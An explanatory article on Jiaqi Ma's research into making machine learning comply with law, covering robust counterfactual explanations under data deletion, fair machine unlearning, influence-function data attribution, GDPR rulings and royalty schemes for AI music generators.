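# Jiaqi Ma on making machine learning comply with law and regulation

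## Jiaqi Ma's idea of regulatable machine learning

Regulatable machine learning is machine learning designed so that an operator can meet legal and regulatory requirements in practice and an outsider can check the result. This is difficult because legislators write about people, decisions and rights, while a trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, adjusted during training to fit examples. A bank can easily delete a customer's record from a database, but it can't simply delete the customer's effect on its credit-scoring model, because that effect is spread across all the parameters.

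Jiaqi Ma, who also publishes as Jiaqi W. Ma, is an assistant professor in the School of Information Sciences at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan and then was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. The school's profile page, *Jiaqi Ma*, lists regulatable machine learning among his research interests, along with recommender systems and learning from graph-structured data, the subjects of much of his earlier work.

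On an older version of his homepage, from about early 2024 judging by its news items, Ma asked how to "operationalize" regulatory principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy, and how to address legal considerations such as copyright. Operationalizing a principle here means replacing it with a procedure that a computer can run and a quantity that someone can measure. The question came first in a list that also covered human interaction with AI systems and learning from messy real-world data, so it describes only one strand of his research. Nearly all the papers in that strand are joint work.

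### Two claims behind the workshops

With Chirag Agarwal, Sarah Tan, Himabindu Lakkaraju and a changing group of students and colleagues, Ma organised a workshop called Regulatable ML at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in December of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In Regulatable ML (2024), their overview of the second workshop, the organisers wrote that translating policies into algorithms is "highly non-trivial" and that there may be "inherent tensions" between regulatory principles.

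The right to explanation shows why the translation is hard. A rule may entitle people to know why a machine refused them a loan without defining what counts as a reason. The lender could list the factors that most affected the decision, or point to past customers whose records shaped the model. It could also give a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to a person's features that would reverse the decision, such as an income $4,000 higher. These answers require different algorithms, and a lender can fully provide one without providing the others. In practice, engineers often choose which to provide, even though the choice is partly a legal one.

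Legal requirements can be in tension with one another. Suppose the lender gives this applicant the $4,000 answer. Other customers then ask the lender to delete their data, and it updates its model accordingly. When the applicant returns a year later with the higher income, the new model refuses again. The lender has honoured both rights, but honouring the deletion requests made its answer to the applicant untrue. Fairness and privacy can also conflict. To compare a model's error rates across ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know people's ethnicity, which is the kind of information privacy rules protect. The first workshop, Regulatable ML (2023), included a talk on whether detecting bias requires processing sensitive data, and another on trade-offs between fairness, privacy and usefulness. The organisers wrote only that there "may be" tensions, and they were right to be cautious, because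 some conflicts come from the algorithm and would disappear with a better one.

The organisers' requests to authors changed considerably between the second and third editions. In Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2024), they asked for studies of the gaps between existing regulations and current research, frameworks for auditing whether models comply, and algorithms that implement the right to explanation and the right to be forgotten. They also welcomed negative results, work on generative models in the creative industries, and work on catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence. Most of these topics concern models that make predictions or decisions about people, and what those people may claim from the models' operators.

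Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2025) omits both of those rights, as well as fairness. Its topics include compliance criteria modelled on the EU AI Act's conformity assessments, in which a provider must use risk assessments, technical documentation and logs to show that a system meets the law's requirements. They also include independent third-party audits, "safety labels" for AI systems, and liability for harm caused by AI agents that are misaligned or that an attacker has compromised. Two more are sandboxing, which confines a system so that it cannot leak data or take unauthorised actions, and "AI Scientist" models, which estimate and explain but do not act. Auditing is the main topic common to both years. Otherwise, the focus moved from what a model decides about a person to what a system might do on its own. When Ma advertised the third workshop in August 2025, he placed it "at the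 intersection between AI safety and regulatory frameworks".

The workshop seems to have no 2026 edition. It is not among the 102 accepted workshops that NeurIPS (2026) lists, nor is it on the list for ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026). If the organisers applied at all, competition may be the whole explanation, since NeurIPS rejected more than three quarters of the proposals it received. NeurIPS did accept a workshop on data attribution and provenance, due on 12 December 2026, but *ATTRIB* (NeurIPS, 2026) does not list Ma among the organisers.

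### What an expert would have to check

Other researchers use "regulatable" with a somewhat different emphasis. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, start from the view of an expert who must vet a finished system. "A requirement that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection," they write, and they conclude that if society wants to regulate AI systems, developers must design them to be regulatable. The two approaches are linked through Xudong Shen, the paper's first author, who helped to organise the 2023 workshop, according to NeurIPS's *Regulatable ML*.

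To find out what experts can check, Shen and his co-authors went through two checklists that governments use when they buy AI systems: the Canadian Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, and the World Economic Forum's AI Procurement in a Box. They sorted the technical criteria into seven groups, including data checks before training, monitoring after deployment, explanation and privacy. Within each group, they separated what experts can do today, what needs new technical work, and what technical work alone cannot settle. They also made the generous assumption that enough qualified reviewers exist, so the gaps they found are in method, not staffing.

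One of their examples is the Canadian directive's requirement that officials test data for unintended biases before a system goes into production. An analyst can measure how often the people who labelled a set of traffic images disagreed, but there is no accepted method for inferring from that score how safely a car trained on the images will drive. In another example, an algorithm may predict the cost of patients' care without bias and still lead to unfair treatment of minority patients if a hospital uses cost as a stand-in for illness, because unequal access to care has kept spending on those patients low. Testing the predictions against the cost data would not reveal this problem, so someone has to know how the hospital uses the predictions.

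Shen and colleagues begin with a whole system and a list of official requirements, and work towards the missing tests. Ma and his co-authors usually take a single right or duty, state it as a mathematical problem and build an algorithm that solves it. This produces results sooner, but the mathematical problem may leave out part of what the law was meant to achieve, and experiments on the algorithm won't reveal the omission. Both groups call for a standard of comparison.

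### Four legal demands as technical problems

The papers on Ma's older homepage cover four such demands. Ma worked with Satyapriya Krishna and Himabindu Lakkaraju on what happens to explanations when people withdraw their data, the problem that their ROCERF algorithm addresses. Alex Oesterling, Ma, Flavio Calmon and Lakkaraju wrote about deleting data without making a model less fair, and Junwei Deng and Ma wrote about royalties for AI-generated music. The first two papers both involve deletion, known technically as machine unlearning. This means updating a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain data, using less computation than retraining from the start on the remaining data.

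| Legal demand | Technical problem | What a checker can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of an automated decision | Find a counterfactual explanation that stays true when the operator updates the model | The promised outcome with the updated model's decision on a person who followed the advice |
| Deletion of personal data | Unlearn the data at less cost than retraining | The updated model with a retrained one |
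| Fairness between groups | Keep true positive rates and false positive rates equal across groups (equalized odds), including after deletions | Both rates, group by group |
| Copyright | Estimate how much each work affected a model or its output, as a basis for payment | The estimate with the change that follows from retraining without the work |

Each row states a narrower version of the law. A person who asks why a decision went against them may want more than a list of things to change. Copyright generally lets an owner refuse permission as well as collect money, but an estimate of influence helps only with payment. But the narrowing gives every row a comparison that someone could carry out, at least in principle.

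### Estimating the effect of one training example

Deletion and copyright belong to different bodies of law, but both raise the question of what a model would have been like without a certain piece of data. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, retrain, and compare the two models. The resulting change in the model's output is the example's leave-one-out influence. Doing this for each of n examples takes n further training runs, which is impractical for a large model. Methods that estimate the effect of training examples with less computation are called data attribution methods. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Ma co-wrote, lists tracing generated content for compliance with copyright and privacy rules among their uses.

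The best-known method is the influence function, a formula that statisticians developed for other purposes and that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought into deep learning in 2017. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss on an example measures how badly the model fits it. If one example receives slightly more or less weight in that average, the best parameters move slightly, and calculus gives the rate at which they move. Removing example i means lowering its weight from 1/n to zero. Multiplying the rate by that change in weight gives the approximate shift in the parameters:

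(1/n) H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. It gives the direction of parameter change that would raise that loss fastest, and how steeply the loss would rise. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained model, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. When example i is removed, the parameters no longer have to fit it, so they shift towards values that fit it worse. They shift furthest in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because moving that way barely worsens the fit to the remaining examples. Combining this shift with the gradient of a particular prediction gives the effect on that prediction.

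A simple example is a model with one parameter, its guess at a typical value among 100 numbers whose mean is 50. If the loss on each number is half the squared distance between the number and the guess, the best guess is the mean. If a value of 149 is removed, the other 99 numbers add up to 5,000 − 149 = 4,851, so the exact new mean is 49. In the formula, H equals 1 because the second derivative of this loss is 1 everywhere, and the gradient for the removed value is 50 − 149 = −99. The formula therefore gives a shift of −99/100 = −0.99 and a new mean of 49.01. The estimate is off by 0.01 because the formula divides by 100, while the exact calculation divides by 99.

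The error grows when many examples are removed at once. Suppose that twenty of the hundred numbers were 149 and all twenty were removed. Adding up twenty separate estimates gives a fall of 19.8, but the mean actually falls by 24.75, from 50 to 25.25. This matters for law because a record company owns thousands of songs and deletion requests can arrive in batches. Deng and colleagues note that researchers who attribute behaviour to groups of examples often assume that individual effects simply add up.

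The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. A neural network's loss has many local minima and flat regions, and training tends to stop before reaching a minimum. Where the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse. Researchers then add a small constant to the diagonal of H, but they have no sure way to choose this constant, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on it. According to the survey, the estimate is also sensitive to network size and training settings, and work by Juhan Bae and colleagues in 2022 showed that for deep networks it approximates a different quantity from leave-one-out influence. Leave-one-out influence, the standard of comparison, is itself unstable because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different networks.

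The size of H is another obstacle. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers replace it with approximations that they can build from gradients alone. When the scores are used for legal purposes, people who gain or lose by them also have a reason to tamper with them. The 2024 programme of *Regulatable ML* at NeurIPS includes a paper by Chhavi Yadav, Ruihan Wu and Kamalika Chaudhuri called *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*.

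### Data attribution as the common method

Ma's older homepage listed data attribution among several "buzzwords", including machine unlearning and explainable machine learning. It has since become central to his work. In *Data Attribution*, a colloquium talk to the computer science department at Illinois in 2024 or later, Ma advocated it as a principled approach to trustworthy AI in general. He described applying it to the copyright problems of generative AI and to counterfactual explanations that remain valid when the training data change. The rest of the talk covered making the methods more robust and efficient, two areas where the influence function is weak.

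In *Data Attribution*, a talk at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Ma (2025) gave a slightly different list. It still included copyright compensation, along with the detection of unsafe training data and explanations that point to the training examples behind a model's output. In the talks, Ma started from a technique and presented legal problems as some of its applications, whereas on his homepage he had started from regulatory principles and looked for techniques.

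Ma's largest recent grant is a CAREER award, which the US National Science Foundation gives to early-career faculty. The award, announced by the university in August 2026, provides $660,307 over five years for a project called "Data Attribution and Curation for Web-Scale AI Systems". According to the announcement, the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Ma receives NSF CAREER award*, he hopes to build tools that help people decide which data to keep, remove, prioritise or compensate for. Removal here is mainly about data quality, since the announcement focuses on noisy and poorly understood data and does not mention regulation, copyright or the right to be forgotten. Ma spoke of "a more transparent basis for recognizing and compensating" the people whose content goes into AI systems. He still lists machine unlearning among his current interests, alongside data compensation,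 under the heading of how data mediate the effects of AI on society.

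## When a deletion request conflicts with explanations and fairness

If a bank tells a refused applicant to raise her income by $5,000, other customers' deletion requests can make that advice false before she has acted on it. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, measured how few deletions this takes. They generated counterfactual explanations with several standard methods, then searched for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would make the most explanations false. One version of the search deletes each example on its own, keeps the most damaging deletion, looks for the worst example to delete next, and so on. They used data on the grades of US law students and on the repayment of home-equity loans. For linear models, removing five examples invalidated up to 95% of the explanations. For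 a mathematical model of very wide neural networks, it took about nine. (The paper's abstract puts the number at two and its introduction at one, so the figures from the experiments are the safer ones to use.)

A few deletions can do this much damage because the standard methods recommend the smallest change that would get a person a favorable decision. People who follow the advice therefore tend to end up just past the model's decision boundary, and a slight shift in the boundary reverses the decision for many of them at once. For linear regression, Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived that the examples that matter most are those with unusual features and an outcome that the model fits badly.

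Random deletions did far less harm. Customers don't coordinate their requests to spoil other people's loan advice, so 95% is a worst case. But their requests may not be random either, since people with unusual financial histories may be more eager to have them erased. Leaving the most critical examples out of training from the start reduced the share of invalidated explanations by at most six percentage points.

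### Advice with a safety margin

*Towards Bridging the Gaps* (Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes giving applicants more cautious advice. Its algorithm, ROCERF, presented at ICML in July 2023, applies to a model that scores each applicant and approves those who score at least zero. An ordinary counterfactual explanation is the set of features nearest to the applicant's own that scores at least zero. ROCERF looks for the nearest set that would still score at least zero after the bank deleted any k of its n training examples and retrained the model.

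Checking this directly is hopeless. With 1,000 examples and five deletions, there are more than eight trillion possible retrained models. ROCERF avoids the retraining by using the influence estimate to predict how each deletion would move the applicant's score. For an applicant with features x, example i gets the number

aᵢ(x) = β(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where β(x) describes how the score responds to each of the model's parameters, and H⁻¹ gᵢ is, up to the factor 1/n, the shift in those parameters when example i goes. In this approximation the effects of several deletions simply add up. The worst possible set of k deletions is therefore the k examples with the lowest numbers, and the algorithm can find them by sorting. One condition replaces the trillions:

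f(x) + (1/n) × (sum of the k lowest aᵢ(x)) ≥ δ

Here f(x) is the current score and δ is a safety margin for errors in the estimate.

Suppose n is 1,000, k is 5 and the five lowest numbers add up to −35. The worst five deletions would then lower the score by 35/1,000 = 0.035. With δ at zero, good advice has to bring the applicant to a score of 0.035 instead of 0. If she now scores −0.5 and each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.1, ordinary advice would be to earn $5,000 more, and ROCERF's would be to earn $5,350 more.

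The numbers aᵢ(x) change with the applicant's features, so the algorithm recalculates them as it searches. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for falling short of the condition. It doubles the weight on the penalty until the result passes, then repeatedly halves the range of possible weights to find the smallest change that still passes.

For logistic regression with regularisation, a standard term that keeps the parameters small, Krishna and colleagues proved that the extra change is at most

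kC / (n‖θ‖)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the model's parameter vector and C is a constant that does not depend on n. Guarding against five deletions among 100,000 customers therefore has a limit a hundred times lower than guarding against five among 1,000, if the parameters are of similar size. The formula shows how the cost shrinks, but it doesn't give a dollar figure, because C is hard to pin down. The proof also assumes that some advice satisfying the condition exists, which was always so for the linear models they tested. They extended the result to nonlinear models, under assumptions that they admit are strong for neural networks.

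The applicant pays for this caution. She has to find the extra $350 even if nobody ever asks the bank to delete anything.

### What the ROCERF experiments tested

Krishna and colleagues used three public datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank customers), COMPAS (18,876 criminal defendants) and Adult (census-type records of 48,842 people). They trained a model on each and generated advice for the people it rejected in the test set. Then they removed 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% or 5% of the training data at random, retrained, and checked whether the advice still worked. They did this 100 times at each rate.

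They compared ROCERF with SCFE, which looks for the smallest sufficient change, and ROAR, which guards against small changes in the model's parameters whatever their cause. They also compared it with a third method, C-CHVAE, which looks for changes that produce data resembling real people's. C-CHVAE recommended much larger changes than ROCERF on every dataset. The table gives the average size of the changes recommended by ROCERF, SCFE and ROAR, measured as a distance between feature vectors.

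| Model | Method | German Credit | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SCFE | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Logistic regression | ROAR | 1.45 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Logistic regression | ROCERF | 1.35 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Neural network | SCFE | 1.18 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | ROAR | 3.84 | 1.09 | 4.07 |
| Neural network | ROCERF | 2.76 | 3.07 | 4.06 |

With logistic regression, ROCERF's advice remained valid in 100% of cases in almost every setting. SCFE's advice failed much more often, even when only 0.5% of the data had been deleted. ROCERF's advice required larger changes than SCFE's, by about 10% on Adult, 12% on COMPAS and 65% on German Credit. Although ROCERF was designed for the loss of only 0.5% of the data, its advice also held up well with up to ten times as many random deletions.

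The neural network results are weaker. On COMPAS, ROCERF's advice remained valid more often than its rivals', but it required changes almost three times as large as ROAR's. On Adult, the two performed about equally. On German Credit, every method reached 100% validity once enough data had been deleted, probably because the retrained networks had started to accept almost everyone. The original network had rejected only 27 people in that test set, so little can be concluded from the result.

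The experiments also don't fully test the theorem. The guarantee requires a δ large enough to cover the error in the influence estimate, but Krishna and colleagues set δ to zero throughout. The guarantee covers the worst possible deletions, while the experiments removed people at random, which Pawelczyk and colleagues had already found to be much less harmful. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that ROCERF works for ordinary deletions with a simple model. A harder test would run Pawelczyk and colleagues' search for the most damaging examples against ROCERF's advice.

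Models also change for reasons other than deletions. Banks add new customers' data and revise their lending policies, and ROCERF accounts for neither. A bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a year, however its model changes in that time. That would protect the applicant against every kind of update, but the bank would sometimes have to make loans that its current model rejects.

### Deleting data from a model trained to be fair

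Deletions can also change how a model treats whole groups. If many members of a minority withdraw their data, the model may become less accurate for those who remain, which gives them a reason to withdraw too. In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024) set out to delete people's data without retraining the model, while keeping the fairness that retraining would have achieved.

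Their main measure is the equalized odds difference, which averages the gap between two groups' true positive rates and the gap between their false positive rates. It is zero when equalized odds holds exactly. Suppose a bank approves 80% of the applicants in group A who would repay and 20% of those who would default, while in group B it approves 60% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so the equalized odds difference is (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15.

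To keep this number low, Oesterling and colleagues add a fairness penalty to the training loss. The penalty compares pairs of people, one from each group, who had the same true outcome. It averages the differences between their scores and squares the result. This only approximates equalized odds, because averaging before squaring means that an advantage for group A among people who repay can cancel out a disadvantage among people who default. A low penalty therefore doesn't ensure a low equalized odds difference, and someone still has to measure the actual rates.

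Ordinary unlearning methods can't handle such a penalty because they assume that the loss is a sum with one term for each person, so that deleting someone means dropping one term. With 600 people in one group and 400 in the other, there are 240,000 possible pairs, and each member of the larger group belongs to 400 of them. Removing one of those members removes all 400 pairs and changes the average. The squaring also multiplies every comparison by every other, so the person's data affect terms that belong to other people.

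The correction starts from the fact that training stops where the loss is lowest, and there its gradient is zero. Once someone leaves, the loss is a different function, and its gradient at the old parameters is no longer zero. Oesterling and colleagues calculate the difference, which they call Δ. It consists of the deleted person's own gradient, with a share of the regularisation, plus the gradient of the old fairness penalty, minus the gradient of the penalty recalculated without that person. They then take one Newton step, which treats the loss as a quadratic bowl and jumps to the bottom:

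new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹Δ

H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. The fairness penalty is quadratic, so the step is inexact only because of the logistic loss.

The parameters after this step still differ slightly from those that retraining would give, and the difference could reveal something about the deleted person. To hide it, the bank adds a random term to the loss when it first trains the model. Training and retraining can then each produce a range of models. For any set of models, the chance that unlearning produces a model in the set is at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus a small constant, and the same bound holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11. More noise gives a smaller ε but a less accurate model.

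Oesterling and colleagues proved two theorems. The first bounds the error of the Newton step, which lets the bank calculate how much noise it needs for a given ε. The second bounds how much the updated model's equalized odds difference can exceed the retrained model's, and this bound shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. This guarantees fairness only relative to retraining, so if retraining would leave a difference of 0.15, the updated model may have one of about 0.15 too.

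### How fair unlearning performed

Oesterling and colleagues ran experiments on COMPAS, Adult and a survey of US high school students, grouping people by race. They deleted up to 20% of the training data at random, up to 20% from the majority only, or up to 10% from the minority only.

In all three settings, their method gave results close to those of retraining with the same fairness penalty. It also had a smaller equalized odds difference than three existing unlearning methods, but those started from models without a fairness penalty, so the comparison mostly shows the value of the penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly. After a random 20% of COMPAS was deleted, the updated model was right 64.2% of the time, the same as retraining with the penalty, compared with 65.4% for retraining without it.

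The hardest case was deletion from the minority group in the Adult dataset. That group makes up about a tenth of the data, so deleting 10% of the dataset from it left almost nobody in the group, and the fairness results varied widely from run to run. Fair retraining had the same problem. No method that imitates retraining can fix this, because the data needed to compare the groups are gone.

The method ran 2 to 20 times faster than retraining. On Adult, deleting 5% of the data took 8.8 seconds, after about six seconds of preparation, while retraining took 36.8 seconds. A bank that can retrain in 37 seconds has little need for a faster method. The saving would matter far more for a large neural network, but the experiments cover only logistic regression. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier work that puts a model of this kind on top of a neural network trained with privacy-protecting noise,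 but they did not try this themselves.

They also relied on the theorem to guarantee erasure and did not test whether the deleted people's influence was gone. The bound is tight only when the number of deletions from each group is at most around the square root of the group's size, or about 100 people in a group of 10,000. Randomly deleting 20% would remove about 2,000 people from that group. The bound still applies at that scale, but it is much looser, so the same ε needs much more noise.

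### What European law requires

Krishna and colleagues read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as giving people both a right to an explanation they can act on and a right to remove their data from all of an organisation's databases and models. The law does not clearly go that far on either right.

The right to explanation has a limited scope. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. It also quoted the GDPR's preamble, which mentions a right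 "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

In February 2025, the Court said more about what an explanation should contain. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell him how far different data would have led to a different result.

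That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it gives this line of research firmer legal support than it had in 2023. But the Court presented it as one suitable form of explanation, not a required one, and was referring to a decision already made. Nothing in the press release requires the explanation to remain true after the model changes. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also concerns decisions already made. It entitles people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a bank's advice is no longer correct after a year, the bank may have treated its customer badly without breaking either rule.

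Whether the right to erasure reaches a trained model depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, found in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Regulators therefore can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous if the chances of extracting personal data from it and of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model.

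Both algorithms work best on logistic regression. A logistic regression credit model may hold only a few dozen numbers computed from thousands of customers' data. A regulator might well consider such a model anonymous, and the right to erasure would then not apply to it. Large neural networks are more likely to retain personal data, but ROCERF's results on them are mixed, and fair unlearning has not been tested on them.

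If a company has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the EDPB says regulators may order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. They must weigh whether the measure is proportionate, and may consider remedies such as retraining. The EDPB's opinion also lists unlearning among the voluntary safeguards a company can adopt to strengthen its case for using people's data. It does not say that every valid erasure request obliges a company to update its model, or that an approximate update would satisfy such a request.

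Jevan Hutson, who directs the technology law and public policy clinic at the University of Washington School of Law, told the school in an interview that it is an open question whether regulators would accept approximate removal as compliance with the GDPR. He still saw a practical use for it in the United States, where by his count the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies about nine times since 2019 to delete models or other products built on improperly obtained data. He thought a company that can show how it removes data has a better chance of avoiding such an order. Fair unlearning depends on regulators accepting an approximation, but ROCERF does not, because a bank can retrain from scratch after every request and still use ROCERF to give advice that stays valid.

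## Sharing revenue with musicians whose work trained a model

A musician may prefer to be paid for her songs rather than have them deleted from a model. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to calculate how much she should get. Junwei Deng and Ma posted the first version in December 2023, and six more authors have joined since.

A developer could instead block outputs that resemble protected songs, but users can often get around such blocks, heavy filtering can make the model worse, and the musicians still earn nothing. A one-time licence pays them a fixed fee, however much the platform later earns. Deng and colleagues prefer royalties because these grow with the platform's revenue. They also point to YouTube, where most rights holders choose to take a share of the revenue from videos that use their music rather than have the videos removed.

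### What the scheme takes from Spotify and YouTube

Spotify collects subscription and advertising revenue in separate pools for each country or region, then pays rights holders in proportion to their tracks' share of all streams. This works because Spotify knows which track each listener played. When someone plays an AI-generated song, the songs that trained the model aren't being streamed, so they have no streams to count.

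YouTube had a similar problem with music in users' videos. Its Content ID system compares the sound of each upload with copyrighted recordings and directs the video's revenue to the owner of any recording it matches. Deng and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. The company running a music generator would pool its revenue as Spotify does, estimate how much each training song contributed to each generated piece, multiply that by how often people streamed or licensed the piece, and divide the pool accordingly. Content ID can't make this estimate, because a generated piece usually contains no recording to match.

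### Generative Content ID

Deng and colleagues call their replacement Generative Content ID. It applies leave-one-out influence to models that write music one event at a time, where an event might be the start of a note or a pause. At each step, the model gives every possible next event a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the events in a piece gives the probability of the whole piece, and the logarithm of that number is its log-likelihood. A training song's influence on the piece is

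log P(piece, full model) − log P(piece, model retrained without the song)

A positive score means that the song made the piece more likely.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so a song's influence on a passage is exactly the sum of its influences on the passage's notes. Suppose the full model gives the first of two notes a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, 0.4. Without a certain song, the probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.2. The song's influence is ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the first note and ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.693 on the second, a total of 0.916. Treating both notes together gives the same answer, ln(0.20/0.08) = 0.916. If an advertiser uses only four bars of a generated piece, the platform can add up the song's influences on the notes in those bars alone. Adding up the influences of several training songs, however, is still an approximation.

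### How TRAK and LoGra reduce the cost

Deng and colleagues avoid retraining a model for every song by using two variants of the influence function that compress the gradients first. The larger of their two models has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers would reduce that to 16 million.

TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. It then treats the network as a much simpler model, similar to logistic regression, for which statisticians have a good formula for the effect of removing an example. It averages over several trained networks to reduce the role of chance. In tests on images and text, TRAK matched a method that trains thousands of models, while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

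*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called LoGra. A layer's gradient is the product of two smaller sets of numbers, the layer's inputs and the sensitivity of the loss to its outputs. LoGra compresses both before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. For a model with eight billion parameters, this reduces the compression matrices from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte. LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times faster than the best earlier method that could run at that scale. A platform could store the compressed gradients of its training songs and compare each new output with them. But calculating those gradients once costs about as much as one pass through the training data, often more than $1 million for a large language model.

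### From scores to payments

Suppose a generated song brings in $100 for rights holders, and three training songs have scores of 6, 3 and 1. The scores add up to 10, so proportional payment gives the songs' owners $60, $30 and $10. Deng and colleagues consider two other rules. Equal shares would give each owner $33.33. Weighting by rank, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, would give $54.55, $27.27 and $18.18.

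A song can also have a negative score if it made the output less likely. If a fourth song scored −2, the total would be 8. Under a strictly proportional split, the first three owners would receive $75, $37.50 and $12.50, and the fourth would owe $25. Deng and colleagues pay only the owners of the highest-scoring songs, which normally excludes negative scores. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sets negative scores to zero. Either way, the fourth owner gets nothing, although the developer copied that song for training too.

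Near-duplicates are a more serious problem. If two owners hold almost identical songs, removing either one changes little because the other remains. Both get a leave-one-out score close to zero, even if the model could not have produced the output without at least one of them.

Wang and colleagues avoid this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. Imagine the owners adding their music to the training set one at a time. Each addition changes the log-likelihood of the output, and an owner's Shapley value is the average change she causes over every possible order:

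φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier owners and i) − v(earlier owners)]

Here v is the log-likelihood under a model trained on the music of the owners in brackets. Suppose either of two duplicate songs raises v by 6, adding the other raises it no further, and an unrelated song always adds 4. Under leave-one-out, the duplicates earn nothing and the unrelated song earns all $100. Under the Shapley rule, each duplicate comes before the other in half of the orderings, so each has a value of 3, and the payments are $30, $30 and $40.

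The disadvantage is that an exact calculation needs a model for every combination of owners, which means 16 models for four owners and more than a million for twenty. Sampling some of the combinations would reduce the computation. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, and tested it on four painters, four brands' logos and five collections of text. The painter whose style an image resembled generally received the largest share. When they asked for logos of brands outside the four owners' data, the shares were almost equal. They see this as a sign of fairness, but it also shows a weakness of paying by shares, because the owners divide the whole sum even when none of them contributed much.

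### How well the estimates match retraining

Deng and colleagues tested their method on two datasets of notes rather than recorded sound, using fixed-length excerpts. MAESTRO contains about 200 hours of mostly classical piano from a competition. For this dataset, they used 5,000 training excerpts and 178 generated ones. TheoryTab contains users' transcriptions of the melodies and chords of pop songs. For this one, they used 28,000 training excerpts and 500 generated ones.

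To check the estimates, they removed random groups of pieces, retrained the model, and compared the actual change in log-likelihood with the sum of each group's estimated scores. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the groups in the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance. They ran the same test on three measures of musical similarity. Two of these use the AI models MERT and CLAP to turn audio into numbers for comparison, and the third, PMI, aligns two melodies and counts the notes that match.

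| Method | MAESTRO | TheoryTab |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| TRAK | 0.301 | 0.366 |
| LoGra | 0.354 | 0.410 |
| MERT similarity | not tested | 0.016 |
| CLAP similarity | not tested | 0.014 |
| PMI similarity | not tested | 0.068 |

Deng and colleagues call the results for TRAK and LoGra "reasonably high" and conclude that the royalty scheme is feasible. The scores are clearly informative, but a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in ranks. The test also checks only the order, so a method could rank every group correctly and still pay one owner ten times too much.

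### Influence and similarity

The similarity measures barely predicted what happened on retraining. But the few pieces that LoGra ranked as most influential also scored much higher than the rest on similarity to the generated music. Some pieces with strongly negative influence were also fairly similar. Perhaps such a piece starts like the generated one but continues differently, so training on it would make the generated continuation less likely.

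Fifteen college students rated the similarity of pairs of generated and training pieces from 1 to 5. Their ratings followed MERT's scores and, like those scores, were high at both ends of LoGra's ranking. The study was small, but it suggests that the mismatch isn't just a fault of the software. In another test, Deng and colleagues removed training pieces with high influence but low similarity and retrained the model. The retrained model gave a generated piece a lower probability than a model retrained without the same number of random pieces. Paying by similarity would have missed the owners of those influential pieces.

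A US copyright owner who alleges infringement typically has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. A similarity test can detect a song that the model has nearly memorised, but it would miss one that helped the model learn a chord progression, which the model then used under a different melody. Deng and colleagues conclude that similarity is a poor basis for royalties.

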